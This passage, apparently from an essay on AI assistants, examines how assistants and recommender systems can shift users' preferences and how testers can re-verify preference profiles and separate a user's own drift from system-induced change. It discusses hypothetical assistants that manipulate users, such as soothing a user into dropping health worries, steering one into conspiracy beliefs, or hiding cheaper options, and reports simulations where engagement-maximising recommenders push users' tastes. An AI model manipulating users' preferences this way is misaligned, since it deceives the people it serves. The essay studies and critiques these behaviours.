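In Diana's case the rule allows only inaction, because each nudge leaves her tired self 110 points worse off than being left alone would. The same is true for Bob and Derek. Carroll and colleagues admit that ParetoUD may be too cautious for many uses. They suggest that when it allows only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran go further, saying that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction often in practice. Their prediction seems right for assistants that deal with contested parts of life, though Taylor's first set of numbers shows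 that ParetoUD does not always recommend inaction.

How the rule applies to Alice depends on what she would do without an assistant. If she would phone the restaurant anyway, ordering the same meal for her leaves none of her selves worse off. If the effort of phoning would have stopped her, her earlier self has grounds to veto the order.

### Becoming someone with different values

Requiring both selves to agree is especially restrictive when a choice will change what a person values. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers his life with close friends and an evening club he helps run, but he knows that as a parent he would care more about the child. L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative because they change some of a person's core values. A parent's preferences last longer than an overnight craving, so there is less reason to side with the earlier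 self.

A popular test for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, is whether they leave people better off by their own judgment. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that a person nudged into a transformative experience may approve of the nudge only because the experience changed her values. According to Carroll and colleagues, he proposes that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them. Carroll and colleagues see ParetoUD as a generalisation of that idea. An assistant that followed ParetoUD could not encourage a user to adopt a child if the user's childless self would object.

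One alternative is to ask which preferences the user would prefer to have. Alice might say she wants to be someone who doesn't crave burgers. But Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences often change together with the ordinary ones. Once he is a parent, he will prefer having a parent's preferences, so his earlier and later higher-order preferences will conflict too.

His own answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), is that a person should act on a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. He treats a person as a collective of these selves, each with different values. Averaging allows a compromise where ParetoUD would deadlock.

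The result then depends on the weights. If the conspiracy theorist Bob has weight *p* and the natural Bob has weight 1 − *p*, converting Bob is worth −100(1 − *p*) + 100*p* per step, and leaving him alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. Converting him is worth more once *p* is above 110/310, or about 35%, so with equal weights the assistant should turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

A designer could give that Bob no weight because a system's manipulation produced him. But the designer would then have already decided which changes count as manipulation, and the averaging would add little. Pettigrew's theory is about people making their own choices, where this problem matters less. The average also needs a common scale for all the selves, which ParetoUD does not need. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reconsidered the weights at every decision might keep abandoning earlier plans.

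### Judging how a change came about

These examples suggest that how a preference formed matters. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which Carroll and colleagues describe as changes that happen to a person without her intending them. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If an assistant never shows the traveller fast trains, she may come to say sincerely that she doesn't care for them. Her answer would be recent and stable, and she would stand by it afterwards. But adapting to limits can also seem healthy, as when an injured runner comes to love swimming, so a narrow set of options does not by itself discredit a preference.

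Nora Ammann, who researches legitimate value change, locates the harm in the process by which values change. In her view, a change is illegitimate if it damages a person's ability to intervene in how their own values develop. An assistant that tells the traveller about the tables and internet on slow trains leaves that ability intact, because she can try a slow train and make up her own mind. An assistant that hides the fast trains damages it, since she doesn't know there is anything to object to. The assistant that mentions the price difference every time she looks at a fast train falls somewhere between. She can see what it is doing and could tell it to stop, but she may not notice its effect on her. Friends, advertisers and habit also change people in ways they don't notice, so applying this view still requires a threshold for how much interference is too much.

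Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment tries to turn such concerns into constraints. The assistant still aims to improve the user's well-being, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions.

- *Inner coherence:* the assistant should not create lasting conflict between the user's immediate wants, her practical goals, her longer-term commitments and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement:* looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
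- *Bounded influence:* her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity:* the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it should keep her future options open.

Bob's case shows why reflective endorsement is not enough on its own. He endorses his conversion afterwards, so it meets that condition, but it fails the epistemic integrity condition because his beliefs have become less accurate.

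The soothing assistant is harder to rule out, because Alice endorses the result and has less inner conflict now that she no longer feels torn between burgers and her health. The assistant failed on epistemic integrity if it told her that fast food was harmless. But if it only stopped mentioning the risks and reassured her in general terms, her beliefs may be no less accurate than before. In that case, bounded influence is the condition most likely to rule the assistant out.

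That condition measures how far preferences move, regardless of what moves them. Kanwal and Tran limit the gap between the user's expected preferences and the baseline at each step, and also the sum of those gaps. Suppose that the traveller's weight on time would have stayed at 0.55 but falls evenly to 0.45 over eight weeks. The weekly gaps grow from 0.0125 to 0.10 and add up to 0.45. The total is the same whether the assistant told her about the tables on slow trains or kept bringing up prices. If her weight then stays at 0.45, each further week adds 0.10, so the sum passes a limit of 1 in week 14, although her preferences stopped changing in week 8. A lasting change, even a beneficial one, eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the sum unless the designer also limits the period over which the gaps are added.

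Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they have not set the tolerances, the distance measure or the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline for an educational assistant than no intervention. They also accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing preferences reflect an addiction. The proposal is therefore currently more useful as a checklist than as a test a system could pass. It improves on a single standard by letting a tester find out which condition failed.

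### What each position would ask the user

These positions would lead to quite different repeated checks. For Alice, they come out as follows.

| Standard | Question for the user | When Alice's assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | None about her present wishes; the tester reuses her old answers | It refuses the order |
| Moment of action | What do you want now? | It orders the food |
| End | Looking back, are you glad of what it did? | She is satisfied afterwards, even if it soothed her |
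| Natural evolution | What would you want if you had never used it? | It orders only if she would have wanted the food anyway |
| Privileged view | Knowing the health risks, and with time to think, what would you choose? | It does what she would choose when calm and informed |
| ParetoUD | Would you ever, before or after any change, rather not have had it? | None of her possible selves is worse off than without it |
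| Weighted average | How much should your past and future wishes count? | It follows the compromise |
| Binding in advance | Did you mean this rule to hold even if you objected later? | It refuses until her cancellation takes effect |
| How the change came about | What changed your mind, and what did the assistant tell you? | It orders if she changed her own mind on accurate information |

For ordinary matters such as trains, asking what the user wants now is a sensible default, because she probably never meant her earlier preference to apply after she changed her mind. The tester should make an exception for rules that the user set to restrain herself. The best way to find out about those rules is to ask her during onboarding what the assistant should do if she later objects to them. Alice might have answered that it should refuse for a day and then do as she says.

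The tester should also look further when a user's preferences have moved in a direction that the assistant encouraged or that made its work easier. The tester can start by asking the user what changed her mind, but she may not know. In the case where the assistant soothed Alice for months, she could sincerely say that she had simply stopped worrying.

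## When to check again and what it costs

After choosing a standard, a tester still has to decide when to apply it again. Each check takes some of the user's time, but the user is also worse off for every month the profile is out of date. For ordinary matters such as train tickets, where the user's current preferences are a sensible standard, the tester can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how often to check.

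### One round of re-verification

Suppose it is October, and the traveller's assistant has been buying her tickets since spring using a profile that gives time a weight of 0.4. At that weight, she would pay at most £6.67 to save an hour. The tester first chooses questions about decisions the assistant will soon face, at prices where a plausible change in the traveller's preferences would change her answer. The tester then offers her five trains that each save an hour, for £5, £8, £10, £12 and £14 extra.

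The user's weight on time is now 0.55, so she accepts every offer except the last. The assistant buys only the £5 train when given the same five offers, so they disagree on three. The user's answers imply a weight between 0.545 and 0.583.

Questions about price would miss preferences that the traveller forms only when she sees an option. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks with simulated users, includes such preferences. For example, a runner may learn that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates only when the agent mentions a pair, and then want them. The five models tested had the most trouble with these preferences and with impossible requests. A good check would therefore also show the traveller something new, such as a particular night train with its price and arrival time.

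The tester should hide the user's old answers until she has given new ones. If the tester writes "In spring you took the slow train to save £10. Is that still right?", the easiest reply is yes, and a stale profile passes even if she hasn't thought about it. Many PRISM-X participants approved their old description and then edited it. Once the user has given her new answers, the tester can point out the three offers where she departed from her profile and ask if she meant to. This catches slips, and the assistant may also learn about her new job this way.

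Someone then has to update the profile, and replacing the old entry loses information. *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory system for language-model agents, keeps a withdrawn preference and marks it as withdrawn. In one of its case studies, the stored record named the old preference, so the agent could recognise three differently worded suggestions that relied on it, which would have been impossible if the preference had been deleted. The preference was also marked as withdrawn, so the agent knew not to use it. Without that mark, it might have followed the suggestions. A record that the traveller preferred cheap trains until October would help in the same way when she asks for "the usual train".

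A new answer may also apply only in some situations. The traveller may want fast trains for work and still like slow ones on holiday. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, sort a user's preferences into stable, contextual and transient ones. Their system's confidence in an unconfirmed entry halves in about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively. They chose these rates because the rates worked best on synthetic conversations, so the figures do not show how quickly real preferences change. Their system can also keep a doubtful claim from affecting replies and drop it after about two weeks unless more evidence arrives.

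The assistant should go back to asking before it buys until it passes a new set of questions. The limit needs to cover only the kind of decision that failed, so the assistant could still claim refunds for cancelled trains. Giving each permission an end date is a simple way to enforce this. If everyone forgets the check, the user then loses some convenience, but the assistant stops spending her money based on an old result.

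One failed round is weak evidence against the profile, because random variation in the user's answers alone makes even a perfect profile fail some checks. A second round a few days later is worth the time before anyone rewrites much of the profile.

### Four triggers

A round can start on a fixed date, after a life event, after a run of corrections, or just before a high-stakes action.

| Trigger | What it is good at catching | Main weakness |
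|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow changes that nobody mentions | Takes the user's time even when nothing has changed |
| Life event | Several related changes at once | The assistant has to hear about the event and see why it matters |
| Run of corrections | Mistakes that annoy the user | Silent about mistakes she does not notice |
| High-stakes action | Errors that would be expensive | Ignores small losses that add up |

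Judging by the HorizonBench survey, checks after most life events would find little, but catching a change that affects every later booking is worth five minutes. A preference may still be changing just after the event, so it makes sense to check soon after the traveller starts her job and again when she has settled in.

An assistant can learn from users' corrections without asking them extra questions, but people differ in how readily they complain. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) had four simulated users rate an assistant's replies and also scored the replies with a single rubric for all users. Among replies that had handled the preference correctly, one user gave a lower score than the rubric 11.0% of the time and another 21.5% of the time. Three complaints in a month may therefore mean a lot from one person and very little from another, so a tester needs to compare each user with their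 own past behaviour.

Before a high-stakes action, the tester can ask about that action alone. Hossain and colleagues prove a simple rule for deciding whether to believe an apparent change of preference, and the same arithmetic applies to a purchase with two options. The burden of asking is measured as a fraction of the loss a mistake would cause. Asking is better than guessing if that burden plus the chance of a misleading answer is less than the chance of a mistake without asking.

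Suppose a question takes 50p worth of the traveller's time and she misreads 5% of questions. For a non-refundable £180 ticket, 50p is about 0.3% of the possible loss, so the assistant should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 5.3%. For a £4 bus fare, 50p is 12.5% of the possible loss, so it should ask only if that chance is above 17.5%.

### How long to wait between scheduled checks

A scheduled check is the only kind that needs no signal from the user, so the tester has to choose the interval between checks, *T* months, in advance. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *r* the average number of preference changes per month, and *L* the loss per month while the profile is out of date.

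The checks cost *c*/*T* per month. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so on average the profile stays stale for half an interval. With *r* changes a month, each costing *LT*/2, the loss from staleness is *rLT*/2 per month. The total is

*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives *c*/*T*² = *rL*/2, so the best interval is

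*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*)).

If a check takes 5 minutes, preferences change 0.1 times a month (about once in ten months), and a stale profile wastes 10 minutes a month, the best interval between checks is √10 months, or about 3.2 months. These inputs are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If preferences change four times as often, the interval only halves, to 1.6 months.

The total time also changes slowly near the best interval. The figures below are in minutes per month and account for a stale profile not being able to become stale again.

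| Interval | Time spent on checks | Loss from a stale profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 3.2 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

With that correction, the exact optimum is about 3.6 months, at almost the same total cost. The simple formula is less accurate when checks take longer. For an hour-long check, it gives 11 months, while the exact optimum is about 20.

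The calculation assumes that every check catches every change, that the new profile is right immediately, and that the user never corrects the assistant between checks. A real check misses some changes. For a user who was 90% consistent, the 20-question check described earlier had a 79% chance of detecting that a profile was out of date on two questions. Missed changes wait for a later check, which raises the average time a profile stays out of date from 0.5 to about 0.77 intervals and shortens the best interval to about 2.6 months. False alarms lengthen the best interval, because each one adds to the average cost of a check.

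Another assumption is that changes are equally likely in every month. *PEARL* (2026), which studies how recommenders can forget outdated preferences, includes a simulation in which the preferences of 75% of users move towards their opposites over three rounds and then stay fixed. The method that explored more while preferences were moving finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best at the time. The researchers built this pattern into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence that people's preferences change this way. But if real changes come in bursts, the traveller needs several checks in the months around her new job and fewer in a quiet year.

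Nobody has measured *r* for everyday choices over a year or more, but Airbnb's search records allow a rough guess. *SIFT* (2026) compares the search filters that each guest used in two separate twelve-month periods, matched by season. For most guests, the most-used filter was different in the second year. If each difference were a lasting change in one preference, and the rate of change were constant, *r* would be at least 0.058 a month, since 1 − e^(−12 × 0.058) is about 0.5. The formula then gives an interval of at most 4.2 months. The true rate may well be lower, because a guest who books a family holiday one year and a work trip the next will use different filters even if their tastes haven't changed.

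### How investment advisers do it

Financial advisers have a similar problem, since a client's circumstances and appetite for risk change after the first interview. A 2017 EU regulation supplementing the MiFID II directive on investment services requires firms with continuing client relationships to have procedures for keeping client information adequate and up to date. Firms that offer periodic suitability assessments must review their recommendations at least once a year, and more often depending on the client's risk profile and the type of product. Later reports may cover only what has changed.

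Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, similarly mention reaching retirement age as an event that might prompt a firm to update a client's profile. They also tell firms to guard against persuading a client to update her profile just to make a product look suitable, and suggest that firms look for profiles that changed shortly before a recommended purchase.

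These rules are a useful precedent for setting a minimum frequency and adding checks where more is at stake. They do not show that a year is the right interval for a shopping or travel assistant, which may make hundreds of small decisions in that time. The firm also reviews its own advice, which would be risky for an assistant that could influence both the questions and the answers.

### Detecting a fall in agreement

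Checking only on a fixed schedule makes no use of evidence that arrives between checks. Suppose the traveller answers about five questions a week while making her ordinary bookings, and the tester records whether each answer matches the profile. A few mismatches are normal, so the tester needs a rule for deciding when there have been too many.

The standard rule for deciding when to check again is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. Suppose a good profile matches 90% of the user's answers, and the tester wants to notice a fall to 70%. Each match adds ln(0.7/0.9), or about −0.25, to a running score, and each mismatch adds ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10. If the score falls below zero, the tester resets it to zero. When the score reaches a set threshold, she checks the user's preferences again.

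While the profile is good, the score tends to fall by about 0.12 per question, so it stays near zero. After agreement drops to 70%, the score rises by an average of 0.154 per question. A threshold of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 questions between false alarms. After the drop, the score takes about 45 questions to reach that threshold.

In general, if agreement falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the average delay is roughly

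log(false-alarm interval) / *D*, where *D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

*D* is the information each question gives about the change. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become extremely rare, no method can have a worst-case delay more than negligibly shorter than this formula gives.

The formula overestimates the delay because one false alarm per 1,000 questions is not extremely rare. The threshold of 6.9 would cause far fewer false alarms than that. A tester who lowered the threshold until she got one per 1,000 questions would detect changes sooner. The last column below shows those delays, calculated with a standard approximation.

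| Agreement falls from 90% to | Information per question | Delay from the formula | Delay with the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.154 | 45 questions (9 weeks) | about 25 questions (5 weeks) |
| 80% | 0.044 | 156 questions (31 weeks) | about 60 questions (12 weeks) |

At five questions a week, 1,000 questions take nearly four years, so false alarms would hardly bother anyone. The delay in noticing a real change is a bigger problem. A fall to 80% could double the number of decisions the assistant gets wrong, and the tester would need about three months to notice, even with the lower threshold.

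Asking the traveller five 15-second questions a week only to keep the score up to date would take over five minutes a month, more than the earlier example's total for checking every three months. It is better to use answers she gives anyway, such as approvals and corrections, although these are weaker evidence than fresh answers because she sees what the assistant proposes before she responds. The tester also has to allow for harder questions. If her trips start to involve more close calls, agreement will fall even though her preferences are the same.

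### Questions before acting and corrections after

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compares questions an agent asks before it acts with corrections it receives afterwards. The paper's agent, PAHF, keeps written notes on each user. It asks the user a question when a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, and it rewrites the relevant note when the user objects to what it did.

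They first analyse the two kinds of feedback mathematically. A user makes *T* requests, and her preferences change at most *K* times. Suppose an agent never uses corrections and is always confident enough not to ask. In the simplest case there are two options, and the right one switches once, at a random moment. The agent gets no information about when this happens, so the best it can do is change its choice halfway through. It is then wrong about a quarter of the time on average, or about 50 times in 200 bookings. An agent that learns from corrections makes only one mistake per change.

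Corrections do not prevent mistakes on ambiguous requests, where the agent lacks information from the start. Let γ be the share of requests that are ambiguous, and suppose the agent asks *k* questions about each one. Every question has *m* possible answers, and any answer cuts the probability of choosing wrongly to at most 1/*m* of what it was. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

*K* + γ*Tm*^(−*k*).

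If a user makes 200 bookings, their preferences change three times, and 10% of the requests are ambiguous, asking one yes-or-no question per ambiguous request limits mistakes to 3 + 10 = 13. Asking three questions per ambiguous request lowers the limit to 5.5.

These limits hold only if the user answers truthfully and objects to every mistake, and if one correction is enough to keep the agent right until the user's preferences next change. The traveller is harder to learn from. If she complains that she would have paid £10 to save an hour, the assistant still does not know whether she would pay £12. She may not complain at all, because the assistant rejected the faster train without showing it to her.

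The proof that corrections are necessary also assumes that a confident agent asks nothing. With scheduled checks, the assistant asks the user questions even when it is confident. If a check came every 20 bookings and caught every change, each change would cause about ten mistakes on average, or 30 for three changes. That is ten times as many as with perfect corrections, but scheduled checks work even for a user who never complains.

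Liang and colleagues then tested four versions of their agent on simulated users. In one setting, a robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users, and in the other, an agent chose products for 20 shoppers. The agents learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and gave them another test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version got right.

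| Version | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections afterwards only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot setting, the version that only asked questions did worse after the change than the version with no memory. Its notes were confident, so it no longer detected ambiguity and rarely asked. This is good evidence that an assistant's uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should check again. The effect was weaker in shopping, where the same version improved on its earlier score but still scored well below the two versions that received corrections.

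Combining questions with corrections was hardly better than corrections alone in the final robot test, although questions prevented many early mistakes. The advantage from corrections probably would not be the same size with real users. The simulated users gave feedback whenever the agent went wrong, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does not deal with inconsistent or mistaken feedback. The simulated users' preferences also changed drastically. In the robot setting, the researchers reversed the beliefs behind each user's preferences, so that someone who drank herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink.

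### Which questions are worth the user's time

The interval formula treats a check as a single cost, but a designer also has to decide which questions to include. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) values a question by all the tasks its answer will be used for. In the paper's example, asking about a preference costs 0.15 and knowing it improves each later task by 0.05. The question isn't worth asking for one task, but its total benefit exceeds its cost if the answer is used more than three times.

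They tested this on 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes, who gave an agent tasks such as booking flights and scheduling meetings. Every task was worth at most 1 point, and the results below are totals over ten tasks, averaged across users.

| Which questions the agent asks | Questions per user | Points before costs | Points after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| All of them | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
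| Those worth asking for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Those worth asking for all later tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| The best choice, knowing the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking everything was worse than asking nothing once the penalty for the questions was subtracted. The method that looked ahead got 84.2% of the benefit of asking everything with 27.6% of the questions. Over ten tasks, its lead over the method that considered only the current task was small enough to be chance. Over 20 tasks, the lead was clearer among users with preferences that were worth asking about only if they would be used repeatedly. All of these comparisons depend on the study's penalties for asking a question and for disclosing personal information.

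Wang and colleagues note that stored answers can become stale, but their calculation doesn't include this. To include it, suppose a preference changes *r* times a month. An answer then lasts 1/*r* months on average, so if the assistant uses it *u* times a month, it gets about *u*/*r* uses before it expires. With *r* at 0.1, the traveller's view on paying to save an hour, used twice a month, gets about 20 uses, while her view on night trains, used once a year, gets less than one. With the values in the example, the assistant should include the first in a regular check and ask about the second when she is about to book a night train, since more may depend on the answer then.

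Questions also differ in how much effort they take. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question one effort point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and found one more tiring, that one had more effort points 75% of the time. Across eight language models doing simulated customer service, a limit of one to three questions per task cut total effort points by 36% to 73%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they had earned without a limit.

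Short checks therefore look practical, but this way of counting unnecessary questions would discourage re-verification. A question counts as unnecessary if the answer is already in the conversation, and one version of the agent blocks questions whose answers are in its memory. That makes sense within a single session, which is how long the memory lasts. Over several months, the same rule would block the questions that could reveal that a profile is out of date. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a company's policy requires, and a designer could exempt re-verification too.

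Guessing can use up a user's patience too. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) gives simulated users a limited number of patience points. A question uses 2 points, a rejected proposal uses 4, and an accepted proposal uses none. If one question is enough to learn what the user wants, asking first uses 2 points. Guessing first uses none if the guess is right, but 6 if it is wrong and the agent then has to ask. Guessing first therefore uses fewer points on average only if the agent has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. The researchers chose the point values, but the calculation shows why an assistant should ask more often when its profile of the user is old than when the profile has just passed a check.

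### When people want the assistant to ask

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied what people want an assistant to do when a preference may have changed. They showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages, with three annotators for each, and had them choose between replies.

| What the reply does | Preference clearly stated | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
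|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledges a change and adapts | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When nothing suggested that a preference had changed, people strongly preferred the assistant to act without checking, so frequent checks on settled preferences would probably annoy them. When there was some doubt, few wanted the assistant to act on the old preference.

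Dey and colleagues built a benchmark from simulated conversations with 250 users to see whether language models make the same distinction. Some users signal a change openly, while others only mention a detail, such as having read most of a book before six in the morning, without saying that their habits have changed. In one example, a woman who normally books three-star hotels says she might spend more on a reunion weekend but has not decided. A good reply is to ask her whether to stay with three stars or look a step higher.

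Given four prewritten replies, two of them suitable, eight models chose a suitable one 85.4% of the time on average. When they wrote their own replies, they took a suitable approach to 83.1% of clearly stated preferences, 47.9% of revised ones and 36.9% of uncertain ones. Most of their replies to uncertain preferences acted on the old preference. The best model, GPT-5.4, took a suitable approach to 62% of uncertain preferences and 68% of revised ones. The study did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

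Giving the models a correct record of which preferences were settled, uncertain or revised had almost no effect, so missing information does not explain the failure. When told which approach to take, the models followed it 95% of the time. This shows that they could write a suitable reply but did not choose the right approach without being told.

Training helped somewhat on four smaller models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable approaches from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding an extra reward when the models' internal representation of their approach matched people's choices raised it to 65.5%, which still left about a third of replies unsuitable.

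A check should therefore test what an assistant does in an ordinary booking, because a multiple-choice test would make these models look much better than they are. The results are also a reason not to let the assistant decide when to check again. A separate program could track when checks are due, count the mismatches and withdraw a permission when it expires. The assistant would then only need to ask when instructed, which the models in this study did reliably.

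## How to tell a user's own change from one the system caused

Well-timed checks could show that the train traveller's weight on time had fallen from 0.55 to 0.45 over two months, but not why. Her assistant may have caused the fall by mentioning prices, or her working hours may have become shorter. To separate the two, a tester needs to know what her weight would be now if she had never used the assistant. If the answer is 0.50, the change splits into

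0.45 − 0.55 = (0.50 − 0.55) + (0.45 − 0.50),

where the first bracket is drift and the second is the induced shift. The tester can measure both numbers on the left, but no question to the traveller can measure the 0.50.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, so measuring it always involves a number that nobody can observe directly. *Causality-Aware Neighborhood Methods for Recommender Systems* (2020) describes the same difficulty for single recommendations. A system either recommends an item to a user or doesn't, so nobody can directly measure the recommendation's effect on that user. A tester has to estimate it from a simulation, from other people, or from the same person at another time.

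### Simulating a recommender before its release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simulation that a company could run before releasing a new recommender. The method starts from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.

A user's choices depend on what is on the list as well as on her preferences. Suppose the traveller picks a fast train 60% of the time. This suggests she prefers fast trains if they make up half of her lists, but slow trains if fast ones make up 80%. In the second case, she picks slow trains 40% of the time even though they are only 20% of the list. Carroll and colleagues account for this by assuming a choice model, a rule for how preferences turn into choices. In their model, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to its share of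 the list multiplied by e^(βv), where v is the item's value to her and β is how consistently she picks what she values.

A neural network then learns how preferences change. It estimates the user's current preferences from the lists and choices so far, and the choice model converts that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices people made, so nobody has to write down how preferences change.

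To test a new recommender, the program estimates a simulated user's preferences, has the recommender produce a list, and draws a choice using the choice model. It then adds that choice to the user's history and repeats. The average over many runs shows how the new recommender would tend to change people's preferences.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

The designer then has to judge whether the predicted change is a problem. Carroll and colleagues list a few changes that they trust, called safe shifts, and treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate. They do not try to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change. Another is the way preferences would develop under a recommender that shows items at random, which at least does not steer anyone on purpose. They would have liked to use the choices of someone who could see and consider everything on offer, but no such person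 exists to supply data.

The distance between a simulated user's preferences and those she would have had under random recommendations can be measured by valuing the same chosen items under both. Suppose she picks items worth 7 points to her at the time. If she would have valued them at only 1 point after the same period with random recommendations, the distance is 6.

Write v_now for the items' value by her preferences at the time, v_start for their value by her initial preferences, and v_random for their value by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. If the designer subtracts a third of each distance from the recommender's reward, it becomes

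v_now − (v_now − v_start)/3 − (v_now − v_random)/3 = (v_now + v_start + v_random)/3.

This gives the three values equal weight, as Carroll and colleagues did in their experiments. The recommender now gains most from items that the user would have valued even without its influence.

### What the penalty achieved and what it cost

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because real people's true preferences aren't known, so there is nothing to check the estimates against. Each simulated user's taste was a point on a circle and tended to move towards whatever the user expected to see more of. Users at two places on the circle chose more consistently, which made them more rewarding to serve. A long-horizon recommender without a penalty drove users to the more rewarding place, while random recommendations let them drift towards the other.

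The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs. The first four recommenders trained with the simulated users, and the last two with the network's imitation of those users, which is all a company would have.

| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
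| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long horizon, no penalty, imitation users | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long horizon, penalty, imitation users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, which has the lowest sum of the first four. Adding the penalty cut its engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. With the imitation users, the loss was 14%. The penalised recommenders have higher sums partly because they were trained to maximise that sum. The higher sums show that the penalty works as intended, but not that users would be better off.

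The network was better at ranking recommenders than at measuring their influence. For the unpenalised recommender in the fifth row, it estimated a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It also estimated the value measured by preferences under random recommendations at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A company relying on the network would have badly underestimated how far this recommender had shifted users' preferences. But the network still rated both penalised long-horizon recommenders far above the two unpenalised ones.

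The method also depends on the choice model. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network wrong values of β, its estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible with full knowledge of the simulated users. Larger errors in β made the results worse. They also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a company could notice in its own data.

Some errors would be harder to notice. Suppose the assistant starts listing the fast train first, and the traveller usually takes the top option. A choice model that ignores position would overestimate her taste for speed, showing it as growing, but might still predict her next choice quite well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different estimates of preferences can imply exactly the same choices.

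The test also favoured the method. In half of the training histories, the recommender had shown an even mix of all content 80% of the time, so the network was trained on something close to the random recommender it later had to simulate. Many companies will have few histories like these.

Re-verifying a user's preferences is harder because she has already spent months with the system. Carroll and colleagues estimate her initial preferences from her later choices, then simulate what she would have come to want if she had used a different recommender from the start. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate.

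No one seems to have published a trial of the whole method on real users. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracked changing tastes in real data on books, including a reader whose interest in children's books fell sharply, but it did not show whether recommendations caused the change. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that, among users who had changed their preferences, changing became harder over time. Amazon's recommendations could be responsible, but its catalogue and customers also changed over those twenty years, and the study had no comparison group.

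### Groups with different exposure

Random assignment provides the comparison that these records lack, as it did in the month-long ChatGPT trial. A company could randomly assign users to receive either an assistant's full recommendations or a plain timetable, then compare the two groups' later preferences.

Large platforms already have much of what they need to tell these changes apart. Collis's *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* describes how companies such as Facebook exclude a holdout group from all their experimental changes to measure their combined long-term effect. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 95% of customers got its recommender and 5% saw popular products instead.

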